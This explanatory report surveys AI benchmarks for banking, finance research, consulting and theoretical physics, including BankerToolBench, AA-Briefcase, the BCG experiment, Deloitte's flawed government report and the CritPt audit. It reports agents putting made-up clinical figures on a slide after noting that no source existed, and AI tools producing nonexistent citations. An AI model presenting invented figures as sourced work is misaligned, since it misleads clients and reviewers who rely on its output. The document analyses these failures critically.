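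The 21 bankers rated only AI work, so there is no human figure to compare with the zero. A senior banker probably wouldn't send on many human analysts' first drafts unchanged either. Lau and colleagues therefore also counted "needs light edits" as acceptable. They found that files scoring above 80% on the rubric were about three times as likely to get one of the top two ratings as files scoring below. GPT-5.4 passed that mark on 16% of the tasks, and on 13% it did so in all three runs, so it was fairly consistent about which tasks it could do. The 16% is only a rough estimate of how much of its work was nearly good enough, because bankers could still reject most files above the mark even if they accepted them three times as often as the rest.

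### How the files went wrong

The Claude models produced attractive spreadsheets but typed in most of the key values instead of calculating them with formulas. GPT-5.4 sometimes did the same. When asked to model Datadog buying PagerDuty under three financing options, it did all the calculations in a separate program and pasted the results into the spreadsheet. The file scored 22%, and changing the purchase price in it would not have updated any other value.

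Bankers often missed this fault. After comparing pairs of files without knowing which model had made them, many admitted that they hadn't checked whether the important cells contained formulas. GDPval relies on the same kind of comparison, so its graders may have missed similar faults.

In another task, GPT-5.4 had to work out whether buying General Dynamics would raise Raytheon's earnings per share. It calculated a rise of 15.2%, while the banker who wrote the task got 14.5%. A managing director would have drawn the same conclusion from either figure. But GPT-5.4 left $1.8 billion of minority interest (outside investors' stakes in Raytheon's subsidiaries) off the balance sheet, so the two sides didn't match. It also typed in values that should have been formulas. The file scored 54%, although it might have passed a test of the final conclusion alone.

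Some mistakes were about finance. In one merger model, an agent added $75 million of expected cost savings to revenue. Other mistakes were inconsistencies within a document, as when a company's annual revenue was $189.5 billion on one slide and $201.0 billion on the next.

Lau and colleagues used a language model to find the earliest clear mistake in each of GPT-5.4's failed runs. That mistake was faulty code or formulas in 41% of the runs, poor reasoning in 27%, giving up on missing data in 18%, and made-up information in 13%. Made-up information is the hardest to spot, because a reviewer working to a deadline would have little reason to doubt it. One agent needed trial results for the drug eblasakimab and found no filings from the company. It had noted that it shouldn't rely on memory, but it put specific clinical figures on the slide anyway.

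The models did poorly partly because they lacked information about how banks do things. Scores rose when the bankers explained industry conventions and the expected layout in their requests. A bank could do this too, but its staff would have to write much longer instructions than they would give a colleague.

### One wrong growth rate

BankerToolBench includes a valuation of Uber that shows how far an error can travel in a linked spreadsheet. A discounted cash flow model forecasts the cash that a company will generate and converts it into today's money. It then adds a terminal value for everything after the forecast ends. In this task the forecast runs from 2025 to 2031, the discount rate is 12%, and the terminal value is 15 times EBITDA in the last year. (EBITDA is profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation.)

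The banker who wrote the task assumed that revenue would grow by 7% a year and operating costs by 6%. This gives an EBITDA of $9.77 billion in 2031. The terminal value in today's money is

15 × 9.77 ÷ 1.12^6.5 ≈ $70.2 billion.

The exponent is 6.5 because the model treats each year's cash as arriving mid-year. Adding the forecast cash flows brings the value of the business to $84.5 billion.

Now suppose that someone types 8% instead of 7% for revenue growth and changes nothing else:

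| In $ billions, rounded | Growth of 7% | Growth of 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2031 | 70.6 | 75.4 |
| Operating costs in 2031 | 60.8 | 60.8 |
| EBITDA in 2031 | 9.8 | 14.5 |
| Terminal value, in today's money | 70.2 | 104.3 |
| Cash flows for 2025–2031, in today's money | 14.4 | 21.9 |
| Value of the business | 84.5 | 126.2 |

Revenue in 2031 is only 7% higher, but the valuation rises by almost half. Costs grow at their own rate, so all the extra revenue becomes profit, which the valuation then multiplies by 15. The mistake also changes the implied share price and the tables that test other assumptions. Every formula still works, so checking the arithmetic would not reveal that the 8% is wrong.

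Claude Opus 4.6 valued Uber at $174.7 billion in this task, while the rubric accepts only values within 5% of $84.5 billion. The model assumed that costs would fall steadily as a share of revenue, which gave an EBITDA of $20.0 billion in 2031, about twice the banker's figure. The request specifies the discount rate and the multiple but not the growth rate, and Uber's revenue had grown by 18% in 2024. With the banker's other assumptions, a growth rate of 7.1% would move the valuation nearly 5% away from $84.5 billion. Unless the task files contain a forecast, this criterion mostly rewards agents whose assumptions about Uber's future happen to match the banker's.

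Claude's workbook also contained no formulas, which is a fault and not a difference of opinion. In a properly linked workbook, correcting a wrong input updates the valuation. A banker who disagreed with Claude's forecast would have had to rebuild the model.

### Finding and calculating figures from filings

Vals AI's Finance Agent benchmark tests the research behind slides and spreadsheets without requiring the agent to produce them. Given a question about public companies, the agent must find the relevant filings, extract the figures and calculate an answer. One question is whether the health insurer Centene owed its policyholders a rebate in 2020 or 2025, and in which year it came closer to owing one. To answer it, the agent must find the share of premium income Centene spent on medical care in each year and compare it with the legal minimum.

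Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026) scores models on 450 private questions, which limits contamination. An answer that fails any "dealbreaker" criterion gets zero, however good the rest is. ProfBench and BankerToolBench have no such rule in their main scores.

On 29 October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon led with 65.4%. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 58.9%, Claude Opus 5.5 58.6% and GPT-6 Astra 53.5%. Price was a poor predictor of score. Muse Spark 1.2 scored 60.6% at $0.77 per question, compared with $4.38 for Gemini 4 Argon. These scores give partial credit to answers that pass every dealbreaker. Vals AI publishes two figures for the best all-pass score, 50.9% and 55.8%, so the best model gave a complete answer to only about half the questions.

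The best score varied widely by type of question, from 84.8% on analysing earnings reports to 52.0% on comparing the valuations of similar companies and 34.5% on financial modelling. The modelling questions require many steps that depend on one another, as in the Uber valuation. GPT-5.4 Nano, a small language model, built a discounted cash flow model whose results were nearly right but not close enough to earn credit.

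Vals AI has made the benchmark harder over time. Claude Opus 4.7 led version 1.1 in May with 64.4%, according to Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* (2026). The same model scored 51.5% on version 2, so the 13-point drop reflects harder questions and stricter grading. Version 2.1 has since replaced version 2.

### How much an exam pass predicts

The CFA study shares some models with the later tests:

| Model | CFA Level I | CFA Level III, average of both parts | PRBench-Finance, hard subset | BankerToolBench |
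|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.1% | 84.6% | 26.6% | 29.4% |
| GPT-5 | 96.7% | 73.4% | 39.4% | – |
| Grok 4 | 95.9% | 79.1% | – | 31.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro passed all three CFA levels comfortably but came last of nine models on BankerToolBench, where it didn't meet all the critical criteria on any task. A CFA pass is not enough to show that a model can do a junior banker's work. The exams also ranked the models differently from PRBench-Finance. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 11 points at Level III but trailed it by 13 on PRBench-Finance's hard questions. At Level I, all three models scored within a point of one another, so those scores can't predict differences in their work.

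The 96% and 29% scores measure different things, so the drop between them doesn't show how much harder real work is than an exam. A CFA score counts correct answers, while a BankerToolBench score counts weighted criteria, many of them about layout and formulas. The subject matter also differs. The CFA programme trains people to analyse and manage investments, and someone who had just passed Level III might also struggle to build a merger model to a bank's standards. None of the three later benchmarks includes a score for human professionals working under the same conditions as the models.

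The date of each test matters too. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came within five points of the lead on BankerToolBench in April, scored 43.0% on Finance Agent v2, where Gemini 4 Argon reached 65.4% in October. LLM Stats' *BankerToolBench* lists only one model, MiniMax M3, which scored 76.1% on the benchmark in June, 18 points above GPT-5.4. M3 scored only 48.3% on Finance Agent v2, well below many other models. Either M3 is unusually good at the kind of task in BankerToolBench or the test conditions helped it. Training on the public tasks could also raise a model's score. When Lau and colleagues trained a small model on 80 of them, its score on the other 20 rose from 1% to 13%.

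Frontier models have probably improved at banking work since April, but a higher rubric score doesn't show that bankers would now send the files. The 21 bankers rated only GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Finding out whether bankers would still send none of the files would require asking them the same question about late-2026 models.

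## Consulting: simulated projects, a field experiment and faulty client reports

Consulting advice is harder to check than a valuation, where a broken formula is clearly an error. Two good consultants can study the same company and recommend different strategies. APEX-Agents mostly avoids this problem by requiring figures as answers, and the top consulting score on it reached 95.3% in November 2026. Evidence about the rest of the job comes from three sources. The AA-Briefcase benchmark grades the files that models produce on their own. Two experiments measured how professionals' work changed when they could use a model. A report that Deloitte wrote for the Australian government in 2025 shows how AI errors can get past a firm's checks and reach the client.

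### AA-Briefcase: 91 tasks in four projects

Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes four simulated projects in data science, product management, banking operations and heavy-industry strategy. Specialists from companies including Google, McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) spent months writing them. Each project runs for several weeks, with two to five tasks a week, and the language model must produce files such as financial models and board presentations. Consultants do all four kinds of work, but only one project is about strategy, and the headline score combines all four.

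Together, the projects have nearly 2,000 source files, and the exports alone contain more than 25,000 Slack messages and 3,500 emails. Some of the files contradict one another. The model works offline, can take up to 500 steps per task, and cannot ask anyone questions.

The tasks in a project build on one another, but a model starts each one without its own earlier work. For later tasks, Artificial Analysis may give every model the same standard versions of the earlier files. This keeps the comparison fair, because an early mistake can't ruin everything after it, but it also removes much of what makes a long project difficult. Suppose a model estimates a market at half its true size in the first week. In a real project, the investment case and the board presentation would both use that figure unless someone noticed the error. In AA-Briefcase, the model loses marks for it once. The results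 therefore show how well models handle 91 separate assignments, but give little evidence of whether a model could run a project from start to finish.

### Who decides what is good analysis

Part of the grading is a rubric of pass-or-fail checks on whether the model followed the instructions, found the requirements hidden in the files, used the right evidence and reached the right conclusions. Judges also compare pairs of submissions from different models and decide which has the more thorough and better supported analysis and, separately, which looks more professional. As in GDPval-AA, these comparisons don't include work by professionals.

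The rubric and the comparisons each have a panel of three LLM judges, but Artificial Analysis assigns each decision to only one judge. This spreads any favouritism across the results, but it means no other judge can correct a mistake. The same judge grades a given rubric check for every model, so the standard for that check is the same for all of them.

The rubric judges see the submission but not the source files. Their instructions are to consider whether a citation is present, specific and well formed, and not to fail a check just because they can't open the cited source. A specific, well-formed citation of a document that doesn't exist could therefore pass.

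Artificial Analysis converts the rubric results into simulated head-to-head matches and combines them with the comparisons of analysis and presentation to produce one Elo rating. A model can therefore raise its rating by making better-looking slides, even if it meets no more of the rubric's criteria.

### Looking finished and being right

When the test came out, Claude Fable 5 had the highest rubric pass rate of any model, but it met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks, about three of the 91. On 31 tasks, no model scored above 50%.

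Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports a Pass@1 of 46.4% for the same model on the original APEX-Agents consulting tasks, also in June. Both figures count only perfect answers, but a short message is much easier to get entirely right than a board presentation.

Weaker models on AA-Briefcase often overlooked relevant files, or handed in something unusable or nothing. Stronger models more often delivered a file that missed some of the requirements, which is harder for a client to notice. Models passed checks less often when the checks depended on more files. Among models that passed at least 30% of all checks, the pass rate was about 55% when the request contained everything needed, and about 40% when the answer required five or more files.

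Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest presentation ratings. Fable 5 looked at images of its own pages an average of 21 times per task and Opus 4.8 12 times, while Gemini 3.1 Pro looked about once every ten tasks. On GDPval, OpenAI had similarly found that GPT-5's files improved after it prompted the model to inspect them. These checks can catch text running off the edge of a slide, but not a budget that is wrong because the model never read the client's email changing it. A professional-looking deck is therefore weak evidence that its contents are right.

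As of 3 December 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* with an Elo rating of 1811, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 1796 and Claude Fable 5.2 with 1781. Each rating has a margin of error of about ten points, so the order of the first two could be due to chance. The highest-rated models from companies other than Anthropic were Meta's Muse Wonder Full (1729) and Google's Gemini 4 Neon (1697).

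Claude Opus 5, released in July, is rated 1653 on the same list. On the usual Elo scale, Sonnet 5.5's 158-point lead means it should win about 71% of comparisons with Opus 5, a large improvement for two months. The ratings don't show how often Sonnet 5.5 meets every criterion, so they can't replace the outdated 3% figure from June.

### The experiment at Boston Consulting Group

Consultants can correct a model's draft before a client sees it, so a model's score on its own may be a poor guide to what a firm would deliver. The best-known study of consultants working with a model is *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), which dates from when GPT-4 was the most capable model available. It involved 758 BCG consultants, about 7% of the firm's consultants below management level.

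Each consultant first did a task without AI, which gave the researchers a measure of individual skill. The researchers then randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in prompting it. The consultants had good reason to try hard, because the top 20% received a special mention to their supervisors and the bottom 5% lost a form of recognition that counts towards the annual bonus.

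About half of the consultants developed a new shoe for a neglected market through 18 subtasks, such as proposing ten ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. The other half used a spreadsheet and notes from staff interviews to advise a chief executive on which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed what the figures meant. A consultant who pasted all the material into GPT-4 and asked for a recommendation would get the wrong brand.

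| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shoe task** | | | |
| Quality, out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Subtasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Time to reach the last subtask | 84 min | 61 min | 65 min |
| **Brand task** | | | |
| Correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Coherence and persuasiveness, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Time taken | 38 min | 31 min | 26 min |

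On the shoe task, GPT-4 improved the quality of consultants' answers by about 32% on average. The often-quoted gain of more than 40% comes from the 2023 working paper, while the lower figure comes from the researchers' later analysis. Consultants who had done worse on the first task gained the most, but the better ones gained too. Three specialists in shoe design later regraded the answers and found slightly larger improvements than the original graders had.

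On the brand task, about 16% of the consultants without AI chose the wrong brand, compared with about 35% of those with GPT-4. Training didn't prevent these errors, and the trained group did worse than the untrained one, although that difference could be due to chance. The consultants with GPT-4 were free to ignore it, and most of them could evidently have solved the case without it.

Graders who didn't know the correct answer rated the AI users' recommendations as more coherent, even when the recommendations were wrong. A manager who judged advice by how well it was argued would therefore have been more likely to accept a bad recommendation from a consultant who had used GPT-4. The same problem appears in AA-Briefcase, which scores presentation and correctness separately.

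Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the uneven boundary between what a model does well and badly a "jagged frontier". Two tasks can seem equally hard to a consultant and still fall on opposite sides of it. The experiment doesn't show how much of a consultant's work falls on each side. Because the researchers tested both tasks in advance and adjusted them until GPT-4 suited one and struggled with the other, averaging the 32% gain and the 19-point loss would not give the effect of AI on consulting. The loss also depends on a single case.

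### Does it hold for newer models?

The BCG experiment didn't test GPT-4 alone, so it couldn't show how the consultants improved or worsened its answers. Merali (2025) later made that comparison with a range of models in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*. The study recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, mostly through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. They worked without AI or with one of 13 models, on tasks that took about 26 minutes on average. Professionals with over five years' experience graded the results from 0 to 7. Participants earned $15 per task, and another $15 for a grade of at least 5.

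AI helped here too, as it had helped BCG's consultants on the shoe task. Across all the models, it raised the average grade from 3.3 to 3.9 and basic pay per minute, which reflects speed, by 81%. Each additional year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%. These figures combine all three professions, so the effect on consultants alone may differ.

The gains were much smaller on tasks that needed several steps in other software, such as making a Gantt chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. On those tasks, Merali couldn't rule out that AI made no difference to speed or quality. This part of the result is probably the most outdated, because the participants had only a text chat and by late 2026 agents could make the chart themselves.

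Merali also had the models do the writing and analysis tasks without human help. People working alone averaged 3.5 on these tasks. The weakest models scored about the same, and people who used them reached about 4.3, better than either did alone. The strongest models scored between 5 and just over 6 on their own, but people who used them still averaged only about 4.3, worse than the models working alone.

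Some participants may hardly have used the model. If a third of them had handed in an answer that scored 6 and the rest had ignored the model and scored 3.5, the average would also be about 4.3. But this can't explain the results with the weakest models, where people must have improved on the drafts they were given. Merali's explanation is that people can improve a draft only if it is not much better than their own work, and that they make a much better draft worse, bringing it closer to their own level.

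The result is more surprising because participants with the strongest models could usually have doubled their pay by submitting the model's answer unchanged. They either didn't recognise how good it was, didn't trust it, or never asked for a complete answer. Experienced BCG consultants might have chosen better than people recruited online, and a 26-minute task leaves little time for careful checking. Still, the result is a warning for firms that rely on human review. OpenAI's estimate of the time saved on GDPval tasks assumes that an expert keeps a good draft and redoes a bad one, but many of the BCG consultants kept a bad draft, and Merali's participants seem to have made good ones worse.

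No comparable study has retested the loss of accuracy on the brand task. AI didn't lower the average grade on any type of task that Merali reports, but none of these tasks was designed to mislead the model. The multi-file checks in AA-Briefcase show that in June 2026 models could still fail to combine information from different files, the weakness behind the loss. But the AA-Briefcase projects are far larger than the BCG case, so a late-2026 model might well choose the right brand. Consultants would still need to learn where that model fails, and they can't learn this from an experiment with GPT-4.

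### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, an IT system that automates penalties for jobseekers. The contract was worth A$439,000, or about US$290,000. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025.

In August, a journalist at the *Australian Financial Review* asked about references that seemed to be wrong. A welfare academic had spotted them, according to correspondence released by DEWR. The references included two books attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford and articles attributed to Carolyn Adams and Terry Carney. DEWR's *Documents Released Under FOI* shows that five days later the journalist sent a second list, of errors in the report's citations of court cases.

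Deloitte agreed to partially refund the Australian government for a flawed report produced with the help of AI. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, says the errors included references to academic work that doesn't exist. Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025) reports that the refund was the final instalment of the contract, but doesn't give the amount.

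The best account of how the firm used AI is a letter that Deloitte (2025) sent to Australia's Department of Finance on 2 September. With DEWR's consent, Deloitte used a set of tools built on ChatGPT to analyse the system's code. Then, shortly before delivering the report, its staff used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's own AI platform, to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. The letter doesn't mention DEWR's consent for this second use.

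Deloitte's investigation concluded that the AI tools had caused errors in the footnotes and the list of references. Staff had given the tools a complete list of sources and the draft citations, and asked them to complete the citations according to a style guide. Deloitte doesn't explain how nonexistent works got into the result, or say whether any were already in the list of sources. A further review found more inaccurate AI output, which the letter doesn't describe.

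The documents show that AI introduced errors while doing a clerical job at the end of the project, but not that it wrote the report's findings or that the findings were wrong. A client might still reasonably doubt the findings, since readers use references to check the argument.

MyAssist also ran on older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and OpenAI had much stronger ones by July 2025. The letter doesn't identify the ChatGPT model or which of the two tools produced the false references. The case is therefore poor evidence about what frontier models do in 2026, but it shows that the model a firm's employees use may be well behind the best one available.

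Deloitte gave two accounts of its checking. In the September letter, it said staff had reviewed the AI output and corrected some errors but missed others. In Deloitte's *Apology* (2025), sent to DEWR on 14 October, its Australian chief executive accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Both accounts can be true if someone looked over the citations without comparing them with the sources, which Deloitte said it had trained the whole team to do. The errors got through because nobody spent the few minutes it takes to look up two books in a publisher's catalogue.

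Neat formatting may have helped to hide the false references, because one with a plausible title, a real scholar's name and page numbers looks the same as a genuine one. AA-Briefcase's rubric judges assess citations by their form, so they could also have missed the false ones.

### Why one refund gives no error rate

No one can calculate an error rate for the reports that firms prepared with AI, because there is no count of the faulty reports or of the total. The public could have heard about the same single case at Deloitte whether one report in a thousand had invented references or one in ten.

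The cases that become public are also unrepresentative. DEWR's report was public, and it cited scholars whose work a specialist would know. Most consulting reports go to private clients who keep them confidential. Readers have fewer chances to catch a fabrication in a slide deck without footnotes, and a wrong market estimate is harder to check than a reference to a book that doesn't exist. The known cases will therefore overrepresent false references relative to errors of analysis.

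Human consultants get references wrong as well, so even a reliable count of faulty AI-assisted reports wouldn't show how many of the errors AI had added. To find out, a firm could take a random sample of its recent reports, some prepared with AI and some without, and have people who don't know which are which check every source and recalculate the main figures. It would also have to record which model each team used, because an error rate measured on GPT-4o would be of little use for estimating the rate for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

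## CritPt: unpublished research problems in theoretical physics

CritPt, pronounced "critical point", tests language models on research problems in theoretical physics instead of exam questions. The answers are numbers or formulas that a program can check, whereas finding the errors in a consulting report takes people who check each source and figure. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes 71 challenges that more than 50 physicists wrote from their own research. GPT-5, the best model tested in the paper, averaged 5.7% without tools. By November 2026 the top score on the original problems was 35.7%. That figure probably understates what models can do, because an audit in September found that many of the questions had faults and that a leading model scored above 80% on most of the test.

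### Problems with no answer online

Senior doctoral students, postdocs and professors at about 30 institutions wrote the challenges, which they compare to the warm-up projects a supervisor might give a new doctoral student. Each challenge took more than 40 hours of expert work, including several rounds of revision and a review by other physicists. Of the 71 challenges, 25 involve condensed matter physics, which includes the study of solids and magnets, and 17 involve quantum information. Nearly half span more than one area.

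A typical challenge changes a published result, applies a known method to a particular system, or requires the solver to fill in steps that a paper left out. The answers are therefore unpublished, even though the methods are published. None of the challenges is an open problem, because each challenge's writer had to know the answer.

Short answers in physics can be easy to guess, because values such as 0, 1/2 and π turn up in many systems. The problem writers therefore ask for answers specific to the system, such as a decimal number, a large integer or a long formula. One problem, from quantum gravity, requires eleven coefficients. When a question needs a yes or a no, the writers ask several related questions and give credit only if every answer is right.

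CritPt also splits each challenge into two to four smaller questions, called checkpoints, for a total of 190. A checkpoint might be an intermediate step or a simpler version of the problem.

### How a program marks the answers

A model first solves the problem in its own words. A second request then asks it to put the final answer into a template of Python code, so that formatting doesn't interfere with the reasoning. The marking depends on the kind of answer:

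| Answer | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Number or list of numbers | Compares each number with the expert's, within a margin that the expert chose. Exact results must agree to 12 significant digits. |
| Formula | Uses SymPy, a program for algebra, to test whether the model's formula is equivalent to the expert's. |
| Python function | Runs the function on inputs that the expert chose and compares the results. |

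An answer with several parts earns credit only if every part is right, so ten correct coefficients out of eleven score zero.

Zhu and colleagues published the solution to one challenge and kept the other 70 private. To get a score, a developer submits answers to all 70 to a server, which returns only the share that were correct. Each account can submit answers ten times a day. These limits make it hard to find an answer by trial and error. They also prevent outsiders from seeing which answers the server rejected or checking whether it was right to reject them.

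### The public example

The published challenge concerns quantum computers, whose units of information, qubits, easily pick up errors. An error-detecting code stores two qubits' worth of information in four physical qubits. Two checks on these four qubits reveal an error in any one of them but don't show how to repair it, so the operator discards the run and starts again. The task is to find the fidelity, here the probability that a run is correct given that it passed the checks.

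Each operation on two qubits, called a gate, goes wrong with probability p, and the 15 possible errors are equally likely. The first two checkpoints use a simple circuit with one gate on each of two pairs of qubits. Three of the 15 errors leave a pair's state unchanged. The other 12 fall into three groups of four, and all the errors in a group do the same damage. A pair is therefore undamaged with probability 1 − 12p/15 and has each kind of damage with probability 4p/15. The answer to the first checkpoint is the probability that both pairs are undamaged, which is (1 − 12p/15)².

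The second checkpoint adds the code's checks. They catch the damage if it affects only one pair, or if the two pairs have different kinds. If both have the same kind, the damage goes unnoticed. This happens with probability 3 × (4p/15)², or 16p²/75. Dividing by the share of runs that pass gives

fidelity = 1 − (16p²/75) ÷ (1 − 8p/5 + 64p²/75).

If 1% of gates go wrong, about 1.6% of runs are faulty before the checks. Among the runs that pass, only about 0.002% are.

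The full challenge has five gates and a fifth qubit that provides another check. Each gate can have no error or one of 15 errors, which makes 16⁵, or about a million, combinations. The solver has to work out which combinations the checks catch and which of the rest cause damage. The answer is again 1 minus a fraction, but the numerator and denominator now include powers of p up to p⁵. The numerator's lowest-order term is 16p²/25, so it takes at least two faulty gates to cause damage that the checks miss.

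Hugging Face's *physics-intern* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash solved this problem in two of 40 attempts. It usually answered that the fidelity was exactly 1, which would mean the noisy circuit worked perfectly. The model had correctly found that the checks catch any single gate error that does harm, but it left out combinations of errors. Another of its formulas gave a probability of 25 for a circuit with no noise.

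A good approximation would score zero, just as such blunders do. If 1% of gates go wrong, the exact answer implies that 0.0066% of the accepted runs are faulty. The much simpler formula 1 − 16p²/25 gives 0.0064%, which might be good enough for someone designing a circuit.

### Whole problems and their parts

Zhu and colleagues ran each model five times on the 70 private challenges and, separately, on their 187 checkpoints. These were the best results:

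| Model (2025) | Challenges, average | Challenges solved consistently | Checkpoints, average | Checkpoints, with earlier answers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with code and web search | 12.6% | 10.0% | 21.4% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5 with code | 10.6% | 8.6% | 20.0% | 23.9% |
| GPT-5 | 5.7% | 4.3% | 15.3% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0% | 0% | 8.1% | 9.1% |
| o3 | 1.4% | 0% | 7.4% | 10.6% |

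Being able to run code nearly doubled GPT-5's score on full challenges. Web search added only two points, which suggests that the answers were hard to find online.

Without tools, GPT-5 scored almost three times as high on checkpoints as on full challenges. One reason could be that an early mistake causes later ones. To test this, Zhu and colleagues gave the model the correct answer to each checkpoint before it attempted the next. Its checkpoint score rose from 15.3% to 20.0%, so earlier mistakes explain some of the failures, but GPT-5 still got four out of five checkpoints wrong. The gap between full challenges and their smaller parts may be larger than these scores show. In the public example, the last checkpoint repeats the full challenge, and if other challenges do the same, the checkpoint average includes many full problems.

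GPT-5 solved a handful of the challenges fairly reliably and almost never solved the others. Its average of 5.7% means 20 correct answers in 350 attempts, and the three challenges it solved consistently could account for 15 of them. No other company's model solved any challenge consistently.

### From 9% to 36%

Artificial Analysis still tests new models on the original 70 problems without tools. Gemini 3 Pro led with 9.1% in late 2025, and GPT-5.5 Pro reached 30.6% by May 2026. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 35.7% on Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* page.

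The top score more than tripled in about half a year, then rose by only five points in the next six months. More reasoning didn't help Fable 5.2, which scored 35.4% at its maximum setting, one fewer correct answer in 350 attempts than at a lower setting. Scores might have leveled off because the remaining problems are much harder, but there is also good evidence that the test rejected correct answers, which can have the same effect.

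### Nine roles for one model

Other developers have raised scores without changing the model. Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, built physics-intern, a harness (software that gives a model tools and organises its work) that divides a problem among nine roles. The same model fills every role, with different instructions for each.

A planner splits the problem into parts and lists conditions the answer must satisfy, such as a fidelity of 1 when there is no noise. A researcher derives results, and another role writes and runs Python code. A reviewer tries to refute each result before the others may rely on it. A critic can challenge results that have passed review, and an adjudicator settles the dispute. In one run on the public example, the critic objected that the formula gave an impossible fidelity of 6.78 at a certain noise level. The adjudicator repeated the calculation,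 got about 0.25 and kept the formula.

| Model | Without harness | With physics-intern |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.7% | 31.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 8.0% | 21.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.6% | 15.7% |

Kimi K2.6 gained partly because physics-intern let it write more before answering. The 8.0% is Artificial Analysis' figure. When Hugging Face ran the model itself without the harness, Kimi solved four of the 70 problems. On 56 others, it reached a limit of about 65,000 tokens (short pieces of text) before giving an answer. Physics-intern calls the model about 32 times per problem and applies the limit to each call, not to the whole solution. With it, Kimi solved 15 problems. It wrote about 15 times as much text and cost about $4 per problem, compared with $14 for GPT-5.5 Pro.

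The harness also let the models run code, which they couldn't do in Artificial Analysis' tests. GPT-5's results show that code alone can make a large difference. Gemini 3 Flash solved the public example in two of 40 attempts without physics-intern and in all 20 attempts with it. But in the runs that Hugging Face describes, a Python program did the hard part by going through the million combinations. A simpler harness, in which one manager writes instructions for helpers that can run code, succeeded 85% of the time. Hugging Face didn't include one model working alone with Python in this comparison, so it is unclear how much the nine roles add. Its early tests suggested that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 gain less from the harness than Gemini does.

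### The audit of September 2026

For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), specialists, mostly from Yale University, checked 56 of the 70 problems. The official answers were private, so the specialists solved the problems themselves. They found faults in 21 problems, repaired 19 and dropped the other two.

One faulty problem is to find the lowest energy of a model of magnetism to three decimal places, but it doesn't specify how to measure the spins. Physicists use two conventions, and the resulting energies differ by a factor of four. A language model could do the physics correctly and still have to guess which convention the writer intended. The repair adds only the missing formula.

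| Model | Original test, 70 problems | Audit, 54 problems after repairs | Tools in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 87.5% | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5 | 28.6% | 78.2% | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | 23.4% | 66.7% | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.7% | 54.6% | No |

The repairs explain little of the increase for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had already scored 82.6% on the 56 problems as originally worded. The other changes must therefore explain most of it: the model had tools, an LLM judge replaced the official marking program, the specialists' answers replaced the official ones, and 14 problems were missing.

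The missing problems can't explain the gap, because Sol would still have scored 66% on the full set if it had failed all 14. Tools can't fully explain it either, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had none in either test. If Gemini had failed all 16 problems absent from the repaired set, it would still have scored 42% on all 70, compared with 17.7% in the other test. Some combination of question repairs, different reference answers and different marking must have added at least 24 points to its score.

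Ansari and colleagues suspect that the official grader marked some correct answers wrong. In another physics benchmark, they found a grading program that gave P/(3√6) zero because the reference answer was written in the equivalent form √6P/18. They couldn't confirm that this happened on CritPt because the server doesn't report results for individual problems. Errors in the official answers would have had the same effect.

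The audit's answers could also be too favourable to the models. Only one specialist reviewed each problem, and reviewers could use AI tools if they verified the results. If a reviewer and a model made the same mistake, the audit would have counted the model's answer as correct. But a separate audit by Anthropic, which was testing its own model, had a similar result. After Anthropic corrected 31 problem statements, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.4%.

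Faulty questions alone would have limited scores on the original test to about 62%, if models could never get credit for a faulty question and the 14 unaudited problems had the same share of faults. The real limit from this cause was probably higher, because a model can sometimes guess the intended convention. No model came close to 62%, so faulty questions can't be the only reason for the low scores. If the official program or answers also rejected correct work, the effective limit was lower, but nobody can calculate it without the server's verdicts.

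Some of the remaining errors were real mistakes in physics. In all four attempts at one problem, GPT-5.6 Sol left out the complex phase of the parameters that describe how particles respond to light. This omission can change the sign of the predicted effect.

### Version 2

CritPt's creators have since released a revised dataset, CritPt v2, but the May 2026 revision of their paper still describes the original. V2 again has 70 problems and uses the official server for marking. The audits suggest that the main corrections needed were to add missing conventions and assumptions and to fix any wrong official answers.

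Models now work in a sandbox, a closed environment where they can run code but can't reach the internet. Physicists routinely use computers for such problems, and a model without code has to do long numerical calculations in text, so the original test partly measured how well models do arithmetic. Blocking internet access keeps models from looking up solutions, which matters more now that the Yale audit has produced reference solutions for 54 of the original problems as material for future tests. A sandbox doesn't prevent developers from training on such solutions, however.

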